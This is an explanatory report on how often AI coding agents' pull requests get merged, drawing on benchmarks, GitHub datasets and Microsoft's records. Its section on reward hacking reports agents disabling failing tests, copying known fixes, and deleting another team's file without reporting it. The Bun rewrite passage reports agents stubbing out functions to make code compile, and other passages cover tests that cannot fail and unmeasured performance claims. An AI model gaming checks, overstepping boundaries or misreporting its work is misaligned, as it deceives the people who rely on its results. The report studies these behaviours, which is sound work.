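One task shows what the extra criteria catch. A command-line program prints warnings from many places in its code, and the agent has to send them all through a single new function. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first line through the new function and printed the others directly. For now, the output is the same as if every line had gone through the function. But if someone later changes the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line of each will arrive there. The change passes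 a test of the output but fails the maintainer's criteria.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released on 27 October, keeps this method but makes the tasks harder. The official solutions change 89% more lines on average than those in version 1.1, and there are 43% more blockers. Cognition put particular weight on thoroughness, which means meeting requirements that the prompt doesn't state but a careful developer would infer. For example, if the prompt describes a bug in one place that also exists in another, the agent should fix both. In the shop's case, the agent would have to notice the gift-card field without a reviewer's help.

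The table gives each model's launch score at its best setting for reasoning effort.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
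| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

The gap between the best and worst of these models was less than 11 points on the older version and is nearly 28 points on the newer one. A benchmark that spells everything out could easily mislead a company choosing a model for vague requests. In November, Anthropic reported a score of 49.1% for its new model Claude Fable 5.2, the highest in its comparison.

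This 49.1% is not directly comparable with the roughly 33% that METR's models averaged, so the 16-point difference does not measure how much agents improved in a year. METR's figure is a share of changes, adjusted for the maintainers' refusal of some human work. Cognition's is an average mark with no such adjustment, and a change can clear every blocker and still lose marks for style. If 60% of a model's changes cleared the blockers and those changes earned 80% of the marks on average, its score would be 48%. The share of changes free of blockers is therefore likely to be higher than the score.

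The tasks differ just as much. METR used existing issues with short fixes in three Python projects, while Cognition's developers built theirs to be difficult. The choice of tasks strongly affects the score. In June, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on the full set of FrontierCode tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. Agents have almost certainly become better at writing mergeable code since METR's study, but measuring how much better would require the same maintainers to review the new models' work on the same issues.

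FrontierCode also has weaknesses. A language model does some of the marking, and Cognition keeps the tasks private so that they don't leak into training data, which makes them hard for outsiders to check. Epoch AI's profile of the earlier version, *FrontierCode 1.1*, is labelled "Not enough info". The benchmark may also be stricter than projects are when they merge changes, and some merged human changes might not get full marks. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the official solution differs from the change that the project merged, in some cases because Cognition's audits had found faults in the original.

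Two smaller tests from autumn 2026 also found that the best models were far from reliable. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) reports results on ten tasks from private company codebases, whose solutions aren't on the public internet. The best performer, Claude Fable 5.1, resolved 38.8%. Ten tasks are very few, and the benchmark is Specific Labs' own. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real work tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee.

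### Satisfying the check without doing the task

The changes that METR's maintainers rejected appear to have been mostly honest attempts. Agents can also pass a check by cheating, which researchers call reward hacking. Spotify's early agents, for example, disabled failing tests. Reward hacking matters more for unattended agents than for interactive ones because nobody is watching when it happens.

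Cheating can also inflate benchmark scores. NIST, the US standards agency, describes agents solving tasks with information they wouldn't have in the real setting, and one of its examples comes from SWE-bench Verified. An agent that finds and copies the original fix will pass every test, and a maintainer might even merge its change, but its score is then weak evidence of how it would handle a new bug.

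On 1 December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched a public comparison of how often agents cheat. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios built around ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) lists the kinds of behaviour that count as cheating: tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a build cache shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

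| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Small differences in this table mean little. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, which spans nearly the whole gap between GPT-6.2 Sol and Gemini 4 Neon. But the gap between the top and bottom of the table is too large to be statistical noise. A company that switched its agents between these models and kept the same prompts and tests could go from almost no cheating to a great deal of it.

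These cheating rates don't carry over directly to pull requests, because Gray Swan chose scenarios in which cheating is possible and detectable, and most bug fixes probably offer less opportunity. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, although it says it pays for the public ones itself. But any count of cheating may miss some cases. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, uses a language model to read the full record of an agent's reasoning and actions, and treats its counts as lower bounds because the model can overlook cheating.

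How often an agent cheats also depends on what it is told will be accepted. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and more than 20,000 agents. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they had seen any other agent's work. Those instructions are similar to a company's policy of merging any change that passes CI.

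Once one agent had cheated, others copied it. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated too. Fewer cheated when the cheat was marked as rejected, but most still did, and 34% cheated even when the rejection came from an AI reviewer. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat also cheated 70% of the time on a new task with an empty record, compared with 32% for agents that had seen no earlier work.

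Vaid's agents shared a record of one another's submissions. Most coding agents don't, but many can read a project's earlier pull requests, including those that reviewers rejected. A team with many agents on one codebase might do better to hide a rejected cheat from them than to leave it visible with a comment explaining what was wrong.

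## What happens to agents' pull requests in public projects

Anyone can see which pull requests a public GitHub project has merged or rejected, and researchers have collected large numbers of these decisions since 2025. This evidence is more realistic than METR's blind review but much less controlled, because developers choose which tasks to give an agent and which results to submit, and often decide whether to merge them.

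### How researchers find agents' pull requests

GitHub doesn't reliably record whether a person or a program wrote a change, so researchers look for marks that the tools leave. Li, Zhang and Hassan (2025), in *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*, searched for the marks of five agents. Devin submits pull requests from its own account. Codex, Copilot and Cursor start their branch names with their own names, as in "codex/". Claude Code adds a line listing Claude as a co-author. Li and colleagues adapted most of these searches from PRarena, a public leaderboard that updates its counts every three hours, according to Willison (2025) in *aavetis/PRarena*.

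Searches for agents' pull requests miss some of them. Claude Code submits pull requests from the developer's account, so only the line it adds identifies them as the agent's (*AgenTag*, 2026). If a developer deletes that line, the pull request looks human and may end up in the human comparison group. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) calls such a group "human" only for brevity, as the group consists of pull requests with no detectable marks of an agent.

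The first version of AIDev, a dataset by Li and colleagues, had 456,535 pull requests, submitted up to 22 June 2025. Codex accounted for 90% of them, although OpenAI had launched it only five weeks earlier. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) describes the version that most later studies use, which has 932,791 pull requests from 116,211 repositories and ends on 1 August 2025. Researchers usually work with a subset of 33,596 pull requests from repositories with more than 100 stars (GitHub's version of bookmarks, and a rough sign of popularity). For these, the dataset also includes review comments, commits and linked issues.

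A pull request in AIDev isn't necessarily one-shot. The records start when someone opens the pull request, and they don't show how many instructions the developer gave the agent before that.

### Claude Code compared with its own users

In *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025) compared 567 pull requests made with Claude Code with 567 that the same developers had submitted to the same projects without it. The pull requests came from 157 projects, and those made with Claude Code dated from its first nine weeks, 24 February to 30 April 2025.

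| Outcome | With Claude Code | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Merged as submitted | 261 (46.0%) | 302 (53.3%) |
| Merged after revision | 214 (37.7%) | 214 (37.7%) |
| Rejected | 92 (16.2%) | 51 (9.0%) |

The projects merged 83.8% of the Claude Code pull requests and 91.0% of the human ones, a statistically significant difference. Among merged pull requests, 54.9% of Claude Code's and 58.5% of the human ones were not revised, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Watanabe and colleagues counted a pull request as unrevised if it had only one commit. This test is crude, because a pull request that already had two commits when it was submitted would presumably count as revised.

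The revisions were often large. The typical revised pull request received two more commits, which changed 94% as many lines as the original submission. Human pull requests needed about as much reworking.

Watanabe and colleagues also read the revisions to all 214 revised Claude Code pull requests. Nearly half of these pull requests (47.7%) had revisions that included a bug fix, 29.0% changed documentation, 27.1% restructured code and 23.4% tidied code style, with some doing several of these. In one case, the original code only printed a warning when it failed to read or write a file. The revision made the program stop so that it couldn't continue with corrupted data. Claude co-authored at least one revision in 41.1% of the revised pull requests.

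These figures suggest that about two thirds of the pull requests (373 of 567) needed no substantial correction, if every bug fix counts as substantial and every other revision as trivial. This estimate is rough because it includes any pull requests that needed a lot of restructuring and leaves out any good code that a project rejected for an unrelated reason.

The study is weaker evidence about unattended agents, because developers mostly used Claude Code interactively in early 2025, and many had probably steered the work and read the result before submitting it. They also gave it somewhat different tasks from those in the human pull requests. For example, 18.8% of the merged Claude Code pull requests in a hand-checked sample involved tests, compared with 4.5% of the human ones.

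### Merge rates by agent

*Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues, 2026) uses AIDev's subset of more popular projects to calculate merge rates for all five agents, leaving out pull requests that were still open. The table's "All submitted" column adds these back, using the totals in *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026). The last column covers only projects with at least 500 stars. It uses counts from *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026), which excludes pull requests that only bots had reviewed.

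| Author | Closed pull requests | Merged, of closed | Merged, of all submitted | Merged, of closed, 500+ stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 20,993 | 85.8% | 83% | 71% |
| Cursor | 1,347 | 74.6% | 65% | 71% |
| Claude Code | 380 | 71.3% | 59% | 61% |
| Devin | 4,673 | 55.5% | 54% | 54% |
| Copilot | 3,891 | 55.0% | 43% | 59% |
| Human | 6,149 | 82.6% | – | – |

Codex's merge rate is 31 percentage points higher than Copilot's among closed pull requests, 40 points higher among all submitted ones and only 12 points higher in the most popular projects. The gap is wider among all submitted pull requests than among closed ones because about 22% of Copilot's were still open, compared with 4% of Codex's. LogicStar, which runs a public tracker of agents' pull requests, excludes open ones because they may be under review or forgotten. That is reasonable for a tracker, but a company gains little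 from a change it requested and never merged.

The human figure makes Codex look better than people, which is probably misleading. Li and colleagues drew their human sample only from projects with at least 500 stars. If Nakashima and colleagues used the same sample, as the size of theirs suggests, the fairer comparison for Codex is 71% against 82.6%.

The tools also submit their work at different points. Copilot opens a draft pull request without asking anyone, whereas Codex opens one only after a person has approved the result. LogicStar therefore warns against using merge rates to judge an agent's quality. Suppose two equally good agents each attempt 100 tasks and get 55 right. One submits everything and has a merge rate of 55%. The other first shows its results to a developer, who discards 36 of the 45 bad ones, so it submits 64 pull requests and has a merge rate of 86%. These are almost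 exactly the rates of Copilot and Codex. Private filtering could account for the whole difference, but AIDev can't show whether it does, because it has no record of the discarded work.

### Who merges the change

The same developer often runs the agent and merges the result. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) checked who merged several hundred changes that agents made to speed up software. The developer who used the agent also merged the change in 81% of cases for Codex, 84% for Claude Code and 95% for Cursor. Copilot, Devin and Google's agent Jules submit from bot accounts, and someone other than the bot merged the change in every case where Qi and colleagues could identify who merged it.

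Developers who merged their own agents' work usually did so in less than an hour (209 of 306 merges), and 97% of those fast merges have no written comment from any person. One was a Codex change to wavesurfer.js, which the project's owner merged four minutes after opening it. The change was meant to save a spectrogram's data so that the program wouldn't recompute it whenever someone zoomed in. It checks for saved data but never saves any, so the program still recomputes the spectrogram.

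Self-merging can't explain all of the differences in merge rates between agents. Cursor's users merged their own changes most often, yet only 42% of Cursor's performance fixes were merged, compared with 73% of Codex's.

Human contributors also merge their own pull requests, which affects any comparison with agents. Qi and colleagues examined every pull request opened between January and June 2025 in five projects that receive many from both agents and people. The projects merged 41% of the agents' pull requests, nearly all of them Devin's, and 80% of the human ones. When someone other than the author had approved a pull request, the rates were 95% for agents and 96% for people. Without such approval, the rates were 12% and 61%, and the author did the merging in 88% of those human merges. If only merges by someone other than the author count, the overall rates are 39% for agents and 35% for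 people.

Reviewers approved 35% of the agents' pull requests and 53% of the human ones. In one of the five projects, crewAI, Devin opened a pull request to delete two lines that duplicated some text sent to a language model. AI reviewers commented two minutes later, but no one approved it, and Devin closed it for inactivity after eight days. Four weeks later, a developer submitted a pull request that deleted the same two lines. A colleague approved it within seven minutes, and it was merged after 14 minutes.

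### Why projects reject agents' pull requests

Most rejections come without an explanation. Nakashima and colleagues read the discussions of 654 rejected pull requests, 109 from each of the five agents and 109 from people, and found no stated reason in 67.9% of them. Among the pull requests from people, 62.4% had no stated reason, so maintainers often leave human contributors without an explanation too.

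Peralta and colleagues examined 353 rejected pull requests from projects with at least 500 stars. They found more reasons for rejection by checking test results, commits and the circumstances of each closure as well as the discussions. In 35.7%, they saw evidence that the agent had failed, such as failing tests or a reviewer's comment that the change didn't work. Another 31.2% had workflow reasons: the change duplicated another one, a newer version had replaced it, or everyone had stopped responding. Some were never meant for merging, as in an example from Nakashima and colleagues where the developer wrote, "Just an experiment to see how copilot would handle this." The remaining 33.1% had no visible reason for rejection.

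Failures could therefore account for anywhere from 36% of rejections, if none of the unexplained ones were failures, to 69%, if all were. Projects rejected about 37% of the pull requests in the set from which Peralta and colleagues drew their sample. So between 13% and 25% of all the closed pull requests failed because of the agent's work, assuming the visible reasons were the real ones.

Devin had a lower merge rate than Codex in this set (54% against 71%), but a slightly smaller share of its closed pull requests visibly failed. Visible failures made up 24% of Devin's rejections and 48% of Codex's, or about 11% of all Devin's closed pull requests and 14% of Codex's. Workflow reasons account for nearly all of the difference in merge rates, at about 21% of Devin's pull requests and 5% of Codex's. These figures are rough because the samples are small (153 and 113 rejections).

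Devin closes its own pull requests after a week of inactivity, and Nakashima and colleagues found that this accounted for 32.1% of its rejections. Some of these pull requests may have been poor, since a maintainer who sees that a change is bad may ignore it, and the closure is then recorded as inactivity.

Some researchers have found that pull requests are rejected mainly because the code doesn't do what it should. Farrag summarises one such study, by Hindi and colleagues, which used a language model to sort rejected pull requests that had review comments. Most rejected pull requests in that study had no comments on specific lines of code. People who comment on lines have usually found something wrong with them, whereas a maintainer can close a duplicate without reading the code, so a sample with comments will contain a higher share of failures. Even in Peralta and colleagues' sample, leaving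 out the unexplained rejections raises the share of agent failures from 36% to 53%.

The reported causes of rejection also depend on the type of evidence used. Watanabe and colleagues, who relied largely on what people had written, attributed only 4.4% of Claude Code's rejections to technical faults, but 64.1% had no explanation. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) falls between these results. According to Farrag, the leading causes in that paper were reviewers abandoning the pull request, duplicates, and failing builds or tests.

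Peralta and colleagues also found that reviewers had visibly helped with 15.4% of 364 merged pull requests. In half of those cases they gave feedback that the agent acted on, and in the other half they added commits themselves. The share is much lower than the 45.1% of merged Claude Code pull requests that needed revision in Watanabe and colleagues' study, mainly because that figure includes changes developers made to their own submissions. The amount of help also varied widely between agents, from 29 of Copilot's 49 merged pull requests to only one of Codex's 167. Codex's users may have corrected the code before submitting it, or nobody may have looked at it closely.

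### Performance fixes, and whether anyone measured them

Changes meant to make software faster are a good test of what merging means, because someone can run the old and new code and compare them. Qi and colleagues used a later version of AIDev that includes Jules and ends on 24 October 2025. Among its 71,677 pull requests, they identified 1,262 whose main purpose was to speed up a program or reduce its use of resources. Projects had decided on 1,105 of these and merged 57% of them.

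Projects merged the agent's fixes more often if they had merged its pull requests before. Projects that had never received a pull request from the agent merged 37% of its fixes. The rate was 31% in projects that had received some but merged none, 51% in those that had merged one to four, 58% for five to 19, and 70% for 20 or more.

Projects that had merged a larger share of agents' earlier pull requests were also more likely to accept new ones. Qi and colleagues built a statistical model that held constant the agent, the size of the change, the type of inefficiency and other factors. The odds of acceptance were 1.3 times as high for each additional ten percentage points in a project's earlier merge rate for agents. They found no link between acceptance and the kind of problem the agent had fixed, the presence of tests or an attached measurement.

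This could mean maintainers come to trust an agent, or learn which tasks it does well. But projects that get poor results probably also stop using an agent before they have merged 20 of its changes, which would produce the same pattern even if nobody's trust increased. And where developers merge their own agents' work, the project's history partly reflects their habits.

The content of a fix made some difference to whether it was accepted. Accepted fixes tended to replace existing code, while rejected ones more often added new mechanisms, such as an extra cache. Separately, Qi and colleagues gave a language model 40 pairs of fixes, each pairing a merged fix with a rejected one by the same agent in the same project. Without seeing the outcomes, the model chose the merged fix in 33 pairs. Maintainers' decisions are therefore unlikely to be arbitrary, although the model may have seen some of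 these projects in training, and some merged fixes may have looked better because reviewers had already improved them.

Few people seem to have checked whether the fixes made the software faster. A measurement accompanied 15% of the merged fixes and 20% of the rejected ones, and reviewers asked for a measurement in 3% of rejections. In one of those cases, a reviewer asked Copilot how much its caching would save in practice. Copilot replied that the gains were "much smaller than initially described", and the project rejected the fix.

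Qi and colleagues then ran some of the fixes themselves:

- They managed to run 23 rejected fixes that had come with a measurement. Six achieved at least half of the promised improvement, four achieved less than that, and 13 failed to deliver it. Six of those 13 made the program slower.
- They also ran 30 merged fixes that included changes to tests. Eighteen delivered a real improvement, three improved performance by less than promised, and nine brought no significant gain or made things worse.

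Qi and colleagues chose the merged and rejected samples differently and tested the merged fixes more thoroughly, so the comparison doesn't show that maintainers are good at picking the fixes that work. For most of the rejected fixes, an AI agent had to invent a workload to run. The merged sample favoured small, self-contained changes, whose benefits disappear most easily, so nine failures in 30 may overstate how often merged fixes fail.

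Fourteen of the 30 merged fixes also changed the program's behavior in ways their descriptions didn't mention. In ten of them, the new code crashed or gave different results on inputs it was supposed to handle. For instance, a faster search in a Java library could no longer find a key if the keys were added in descending order.

The tests submitted with the fixes would rarely have shown that a fix had no effect. For 17 of the 28 merged fixes whose tests could run on the old code, the tests passed on that code too. Another agent's test, for a build tool called Rsbuild, allowed 100 milliseconds for a calculation that took the old code about 0.04 milliseconds, so the code could become 2,000 times slower and still pass.

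### Using merge rates with care

A merge rate is useful when the same people give an agent similar work over time, since a sudden fall probably means something has gone wrong. Comparisons between agents or projects are much harder to interpret, and even a single agent's rate differs between studies. Claude Code's rate was 61% in Peralta and colleagues' set of highly popular projects, 71.3% in Nakashima and colleagues' broader set, and 83.8% in Watanabe and colleagues' study, which included projects with as few as ten stars. *What 220,000 Pull Requests Reveal About Where Coding Agents Actually Excel* (2026) reports a rate of 84.3% from a study of Python projects by Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh.

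Developers can raise the merge rate by giving agents easier tasks. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* found that projects merged 84% of agents' documentation changes but only 55% of their performance changes. Documentation doesn't explain Codex's lead over Copilot, since it made up about 12% of Codex's pull requests and 9% of Copilot's, according to the counts in *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026). Bug fixes might explain part of the lead, as they made up about 20% of Codex's pull requests and 40% of Copilot's. These labels don't measure difficulty, because correcting a spelling mistake in an error message and repairing a database can both count as bug fixes.

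Simple models can predict acceptance fairly well without examining what the code does. In *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests*, Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues (2026) trained such models on details like the length of the description, the number of changed lines and the popularity of the project. The best models scored above 0.95 on F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. But most pull requests are accepted, so a program that predicted "merged" every time would score about 0.87 at the acceptance rates in Nakashima and colleagues' data. The models may also have learned to recognise particular projects by their popularity, which would fit Qi and colleagues' finding that the project's history matters so much.

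All of these rates come from old models. Nakashima and colleagues' data end in August 2025 and Qi and colleagues' in October 2025, before the release of any model in the FrontierCode comparison. Today's agents would almost certainly do better on the same tasks, but merge rates might not rise much, because developers may give harder work to agents they trust more. From May to October 2025, the monthly merge rate for performance fixes stayed between 53% and 69%.

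A company can get more informative figures from its own projects by counting from each initial request. It would need to include results that developers discarded before submitting them, and record who merged each change and how much of it people had to rewrite.

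## Which tasks can be handed over in one go

Microsoft's *Ten Months with Copilot Coding Agent in dotnet/runtime* covers all 878 pull requests that GitHub's Copilot agent opened between 19 May 2025 and 22 March 2026 in dotnet/runtime, the core of Microsoft's .NET platform for building and running software. They include 59 in which the agent changed nothing, so failed requests are easier to see than in most public data. By the end of the period, maintainers had merged 535 and closed 253 without merging, a merge rate of 67.9% among those decided. The rate for Microsoft's own engineers was 87.1%, although they tended to keep the harder work for themselves.

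The agent's results varied with the type of task. The table leaves out 26 pull requests that fit none of the types.

| Type of task | Pull requests | Merged, of those decided |
|---|---|---|
| Removal and cleanup | 77 | 84.7% |
| Testing | 99 | 75.6% |
| Refactoring (restructuring code) | 86 | 69.7% |
| Bug fix | 317 | 69.4% |
| Documentation | 52 | 68.1% |
| Update or upgrade | 44 | 67.4% |
| New feature | 131 | 64.5% |
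| Performance | 46 | 54.5% |

The 30-point difference between cleanup and performance is too large to be chance, but most of the differences in the middle of the table could be. In the public projects described earlier, agents did about equally badly at performance work (55%) but much better at documentation (84%), so the type of task is only a rough guide. A task is easier to hand over if the request states the result clearly, the agent can check its work automatically, and the work depends little on unwritten knowledge. Handing it over is also safer if a mistake would do limited damage.

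### Stating the result

Stephen Toub, the engineer who wrote Microsoft's account, once used his phone on a flight to ask the agent to remove two obsolete settings from the code. He explained the goal and how to treat different kinds of file. The agent made the change across 112 files, but it searched only part of the codebase until he told it to search everything.

The agent also tended to fix only what an issue described. One issue reported that a text decoder gave a false error when the input contained spaces and there was little room for the output. The agent fixed that case correctly and maintainers merged the change. The developer who had reported the bug then found variations of it and had to open another pull request.

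Pansuriya and colleagues found that the clarity of a pull request's title and description was among the best predictors of whether a project would accept it. This is weak evidence about the requests given to agents, because the title and description are usually written after the work is done.

### Checking the result

When Microsoft first switched the agent on, a firewall stopped it from downloading packages the project needed, so it couldn't compile its changes or run the tests. Nobody had written instructions for building the project either. Maintainers merged 38.1% of the pull requests from before the first setup changes and 69% of later ones. Microsoft concludes that preparation matters more than the model.

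The comparison doesn't fully support that conclusion. The agent opened only 24 pull requests in May 2025, so the earlier rate comes from a very small sample, and the later period includes newer models and better-chosen tasks. But the merge rate never fell below 58% in later months, and it's hard to see how an agent could work reliably on code it can't run.

Some work remained hard to check. The agent ran on Linux and couldn't test code written for Windows, so people had to wait for CI and pass failures back to it. It also claimed speed improvements without measuring them. Microsoft now requires measurements for every performance change and has connected the agent to a benchmarking service. The agent once used the service to test its own optimization, got disappointing results and found that its approach was flawed.

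Automatic checks help only if they test for the right behavior. The agent sometimes wrote tests that treated an existing bug as correct, so a future fix would fail them. Test code made up 65.7% of the lines it added in merged pull requests, so reviewers can't dismiss new tests as minor or harmless.

### Unwritten knowledge

One issue was a proposal for .NET to reject certain odd search patterns it had always accepted. The agent made the change neatly and altered the tests that now failed. When Toub read the altered tests, he realized the old behavior was deliberate and closed both the pull request and the issue. The agent had made the requested change, but the issue didn't include the reason for the existing design.

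Teams can write some of this knowledge down. For instance, Microsoft's instructions now tell the agent not to test the exact wording of error messages, because .NET may translate them. After the team added guidelines like this, reviewers had to delete or rewrite fewer of the agent's tests.

The agent did better in a newer Microsoft project, a C# toolkit for the Model Context Protocol, where maintainers merged 77.3% of its decided pull requests. The project began in spring 2025, and much of the work consists of implementing a published specification. The specification may have helped more than the codebase being new, since the merge rate was lower in Aspire, which Microsoft started in 2023 (64.8%), than in the decades-old C# compiler (74.7%).

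Missing information rarely appears as a stated reason for rejection. Among 545 rejected agent pull requests, Nakashima and colleagues found only two in which the agent couldn't reach private data or other material it needed. The true number could be much higher, since most rejections came without an explanation.

### Limiting the damage

How much damage a mistake could do if nobody notices it in time has little to do with how likely an agent is to succeed. Isolated machines like Stripe's limit what an agent can break while it is working, but they don't protect against a bad change once someone has merged and released it.

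Microsoft's maintainers were cautious about giving the agent C++ code from the core of .NET, where the compiler catches fewer mistakes than it does in C#. They gave it only a few carefully selected tasks there, so Microsoft says the agent's high merge rate on that code is misleading.

Experiments are much safer to hand over. Toub asked the agent to try a new way of searching text, and it wrote and tested several hundred lines of code. Measurements showed the idea wasn't worth adopting, so he closed the pull request. The closed pull request counts as a failure in the merge rate, though Toub thinks the experiment saved a developer hours of work.

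### Very large tasks with an existing answer

Small changes did best at dotnet/runtime, where maintainers merged 80% of pull requests with one to ten changed lines and 64% of those with 101 to 500. The rate rose to 71.9% for changes of more than 1,000 lines, which Microsoft attributes to careful scoping and mechanical work. Only 32 pull requests of that size had been merged or closed, so the rise could be chance. Nakashima and colleagues found eight agent pull requests that people had rejected for being too large, seven of them from Claude Code, and none among 109 rejected human pull requests. Those numbers are also too small to show much.

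Two rewrites in 2026 were far larger than anything in these records. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory mistakes that had caused crashes. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) describes how GitHub moved the software behind its Copilot agent from TypeScript to Rust, a project that Toub also led.

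| | Bun | GitHub's Copilot runtime |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 535,496 lines of old code | More than 800,000 lines of new code |
| Time taken | 11 days | About 14.5 weeks |
| How the code was merged | One pull request | 128 pull requests |
| AI cost | About $165,000 | About $120,000 |
| Estimate without agents | Three engineers for about a year | A whole team for a year or two |

The estimates in the last row come from the engineers who led the projects. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and made the model he used, a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. Toub works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub.

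Both projects began with a working program that defined the correct behavior. When a translated function behaved oddly, an agent could compare it with the original. Bun's tests were also written in TypeScript, so they ran on the new version without changes. On one platform, they made nearly 1.4 million checks. GitHub replaced one component at a time and shipped 135 releases during the process, so its developers could check early whether each new part worked with the rest. Engineer's Codex points out that entirely new software is harder for agents because people often discover what they want through trial and error.

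Neither rewrite was one-shot. Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate Zig patterns into Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide. He then tried the process on three of the 1,448 files. In the full run, one copy of Claude translated a file, two others looked for faults and another applied the corrections. About 64 copies ran at once at the busiest times.

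Sumner watched the work for most of the 11 days. Within about two minutes of his starting the full run, the copies were disrupting one another's work with version-control commands. Later, when he told them to get the code to compile, they replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins. Both times he changed the instructions and continued. An unattended run from a single request might have wasted days on either problem.

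Sumner merged the new version after it had passed every test on all six platforms and he had checked that the tests were really running. He counts 19 faults that the rewrite introduced, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, the original code updated a list inside a debugging check. Zig ran the check in every build, but Rust left it out of release builds, so the list went out of date and automatic page updates broke for some developers. The new version also fixes 128 bugs from the old one.

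GitHub publicly credited "just one engineer and a team of agents" with migrating the Copilot runtime to Rust. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, calls this true only in a narrow sense, since teammates of the engineer, Toub, reviewed the work and built the connections to other software. Toub spent roughly three weeks on the migration. The 128 pull requests averaged more than 6,000 lines of new code each, and no human read all of the code. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) lists automated testing and human review among GitHub's methods.

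### When delegation saves time

A suitable task may still not be worth handing over. Let *w* be the time a developer would need to write the change by hand, *s* the time to specify it for an agent, *r* the time to review the result and *c* the time to correct a faulty one. Let *p* be the chance that the result needs no correction. On average, delegation saves time when

*s* + *r* + (1 − *p*)*c* < *w*

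or, rearranged to show how reliable the agent has to be,

*p* > 1 − (*w* − *s* − *r*)/*c*

Suppose a change would take 60 minutes by hand. Delegating it takes 5 minutes to specify and 15 to review, plus 50 to correct if the agent gets it wrong. Specifying and reviewing take 40 minutes less than doing the work by hand, so delegating the change saves time on average if *p*, the probability that it needs no correction, is above 0.20. If the same change takes 30 minutes to review and 70 to correct, the difference is only 25 minutes, and *p* must be above about 0.64.

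In the second case, correcting the agent's work takes longer than starting again. A developer who realised this after the review could discard the attempt and write the change by hand in 60 minutes, which would lower the threshold to about 0.58. Developers don't always realise this in time. At dotnet/runtime, one change went through more than 20 commits before the maintainers gave up on it.

Delegation saves the most time when the work is slow to do but quick to check. Toub gave the agent a bug in an unfamiliar part of .NET that he expected to spend hours, perhaps a day, finding himself. The agent found it and wrote a one-line fix, which took five minutes to review. If the job would have taken four hours by hand and the request took five minutes, delegation would save time even if the agent succeeded only about 4% of the time and every failure meant doing the whole job by hand.

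Microsoft's records give a rough idea of *p*. Of the 788 decided pull requests, maintainers merged 158, or about 20%, with no further commits after a person first commented. They merged another 177 after one to three more commits. If all of those corrections were trivial, *p* would be about 43%, which is enough for the first invented case but not for the second. Another 112 were drafts that expired or that people abandoned, and some may have been good. Today's agents would probably do better, as many of these pull requests came from 2025 models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5.

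The formula leaves out faults that reviewers miss. Suppose these are five percentage points more common in agents' changes than in handwritten ones, and each takes four hours to deal with later. That adds an average of 12 minutes to each delegated change, which raises one threshold from 0.20 to 0.44 and the other from 0.64 to 0.81.

It also leaves out the cost of running the agent and the time spent waiting for it. At dotnet/runtime, the agent at first spent 20 minutes building the project before it looked at any request, so even a small adjustment took at least half an hour. The wait is a minor problem if the developer has other work to do, but it matters if a release depends on the fix.

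Finally, the formula adds up everyone's time as if it belonged to one person. On the flight where he removed the obsolete settings, Toub opened nine pull requests from his phone. He estimated that they needed five to nine hours of careful review, most of it from colleagues with other work to do. But a team that reviews everything would have reviewed handwritten changes too, so for the team as a whole, the agent adds only the review time beyond what those changes would have needed. That extra time is hard to predict. Pansuriya and colleagues had only modest success predicting comment counts and time to merge from what is visible when a pull request opens.

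### Several attempts, or a plan first

If the first attempt is faulty, a developer can ask for another instead of correcting it. Reading the second attempt takes *r* minutes and saves *c* minutes if the attempt is good, so asking for one is worthwhile when its chance of success is above *r*/*c*. In the two invented cases, this threshold is 0.30 and about 0.43. If automatic tests can reliably pick out a good attempt, the agent can make several and a person needs to review only one.

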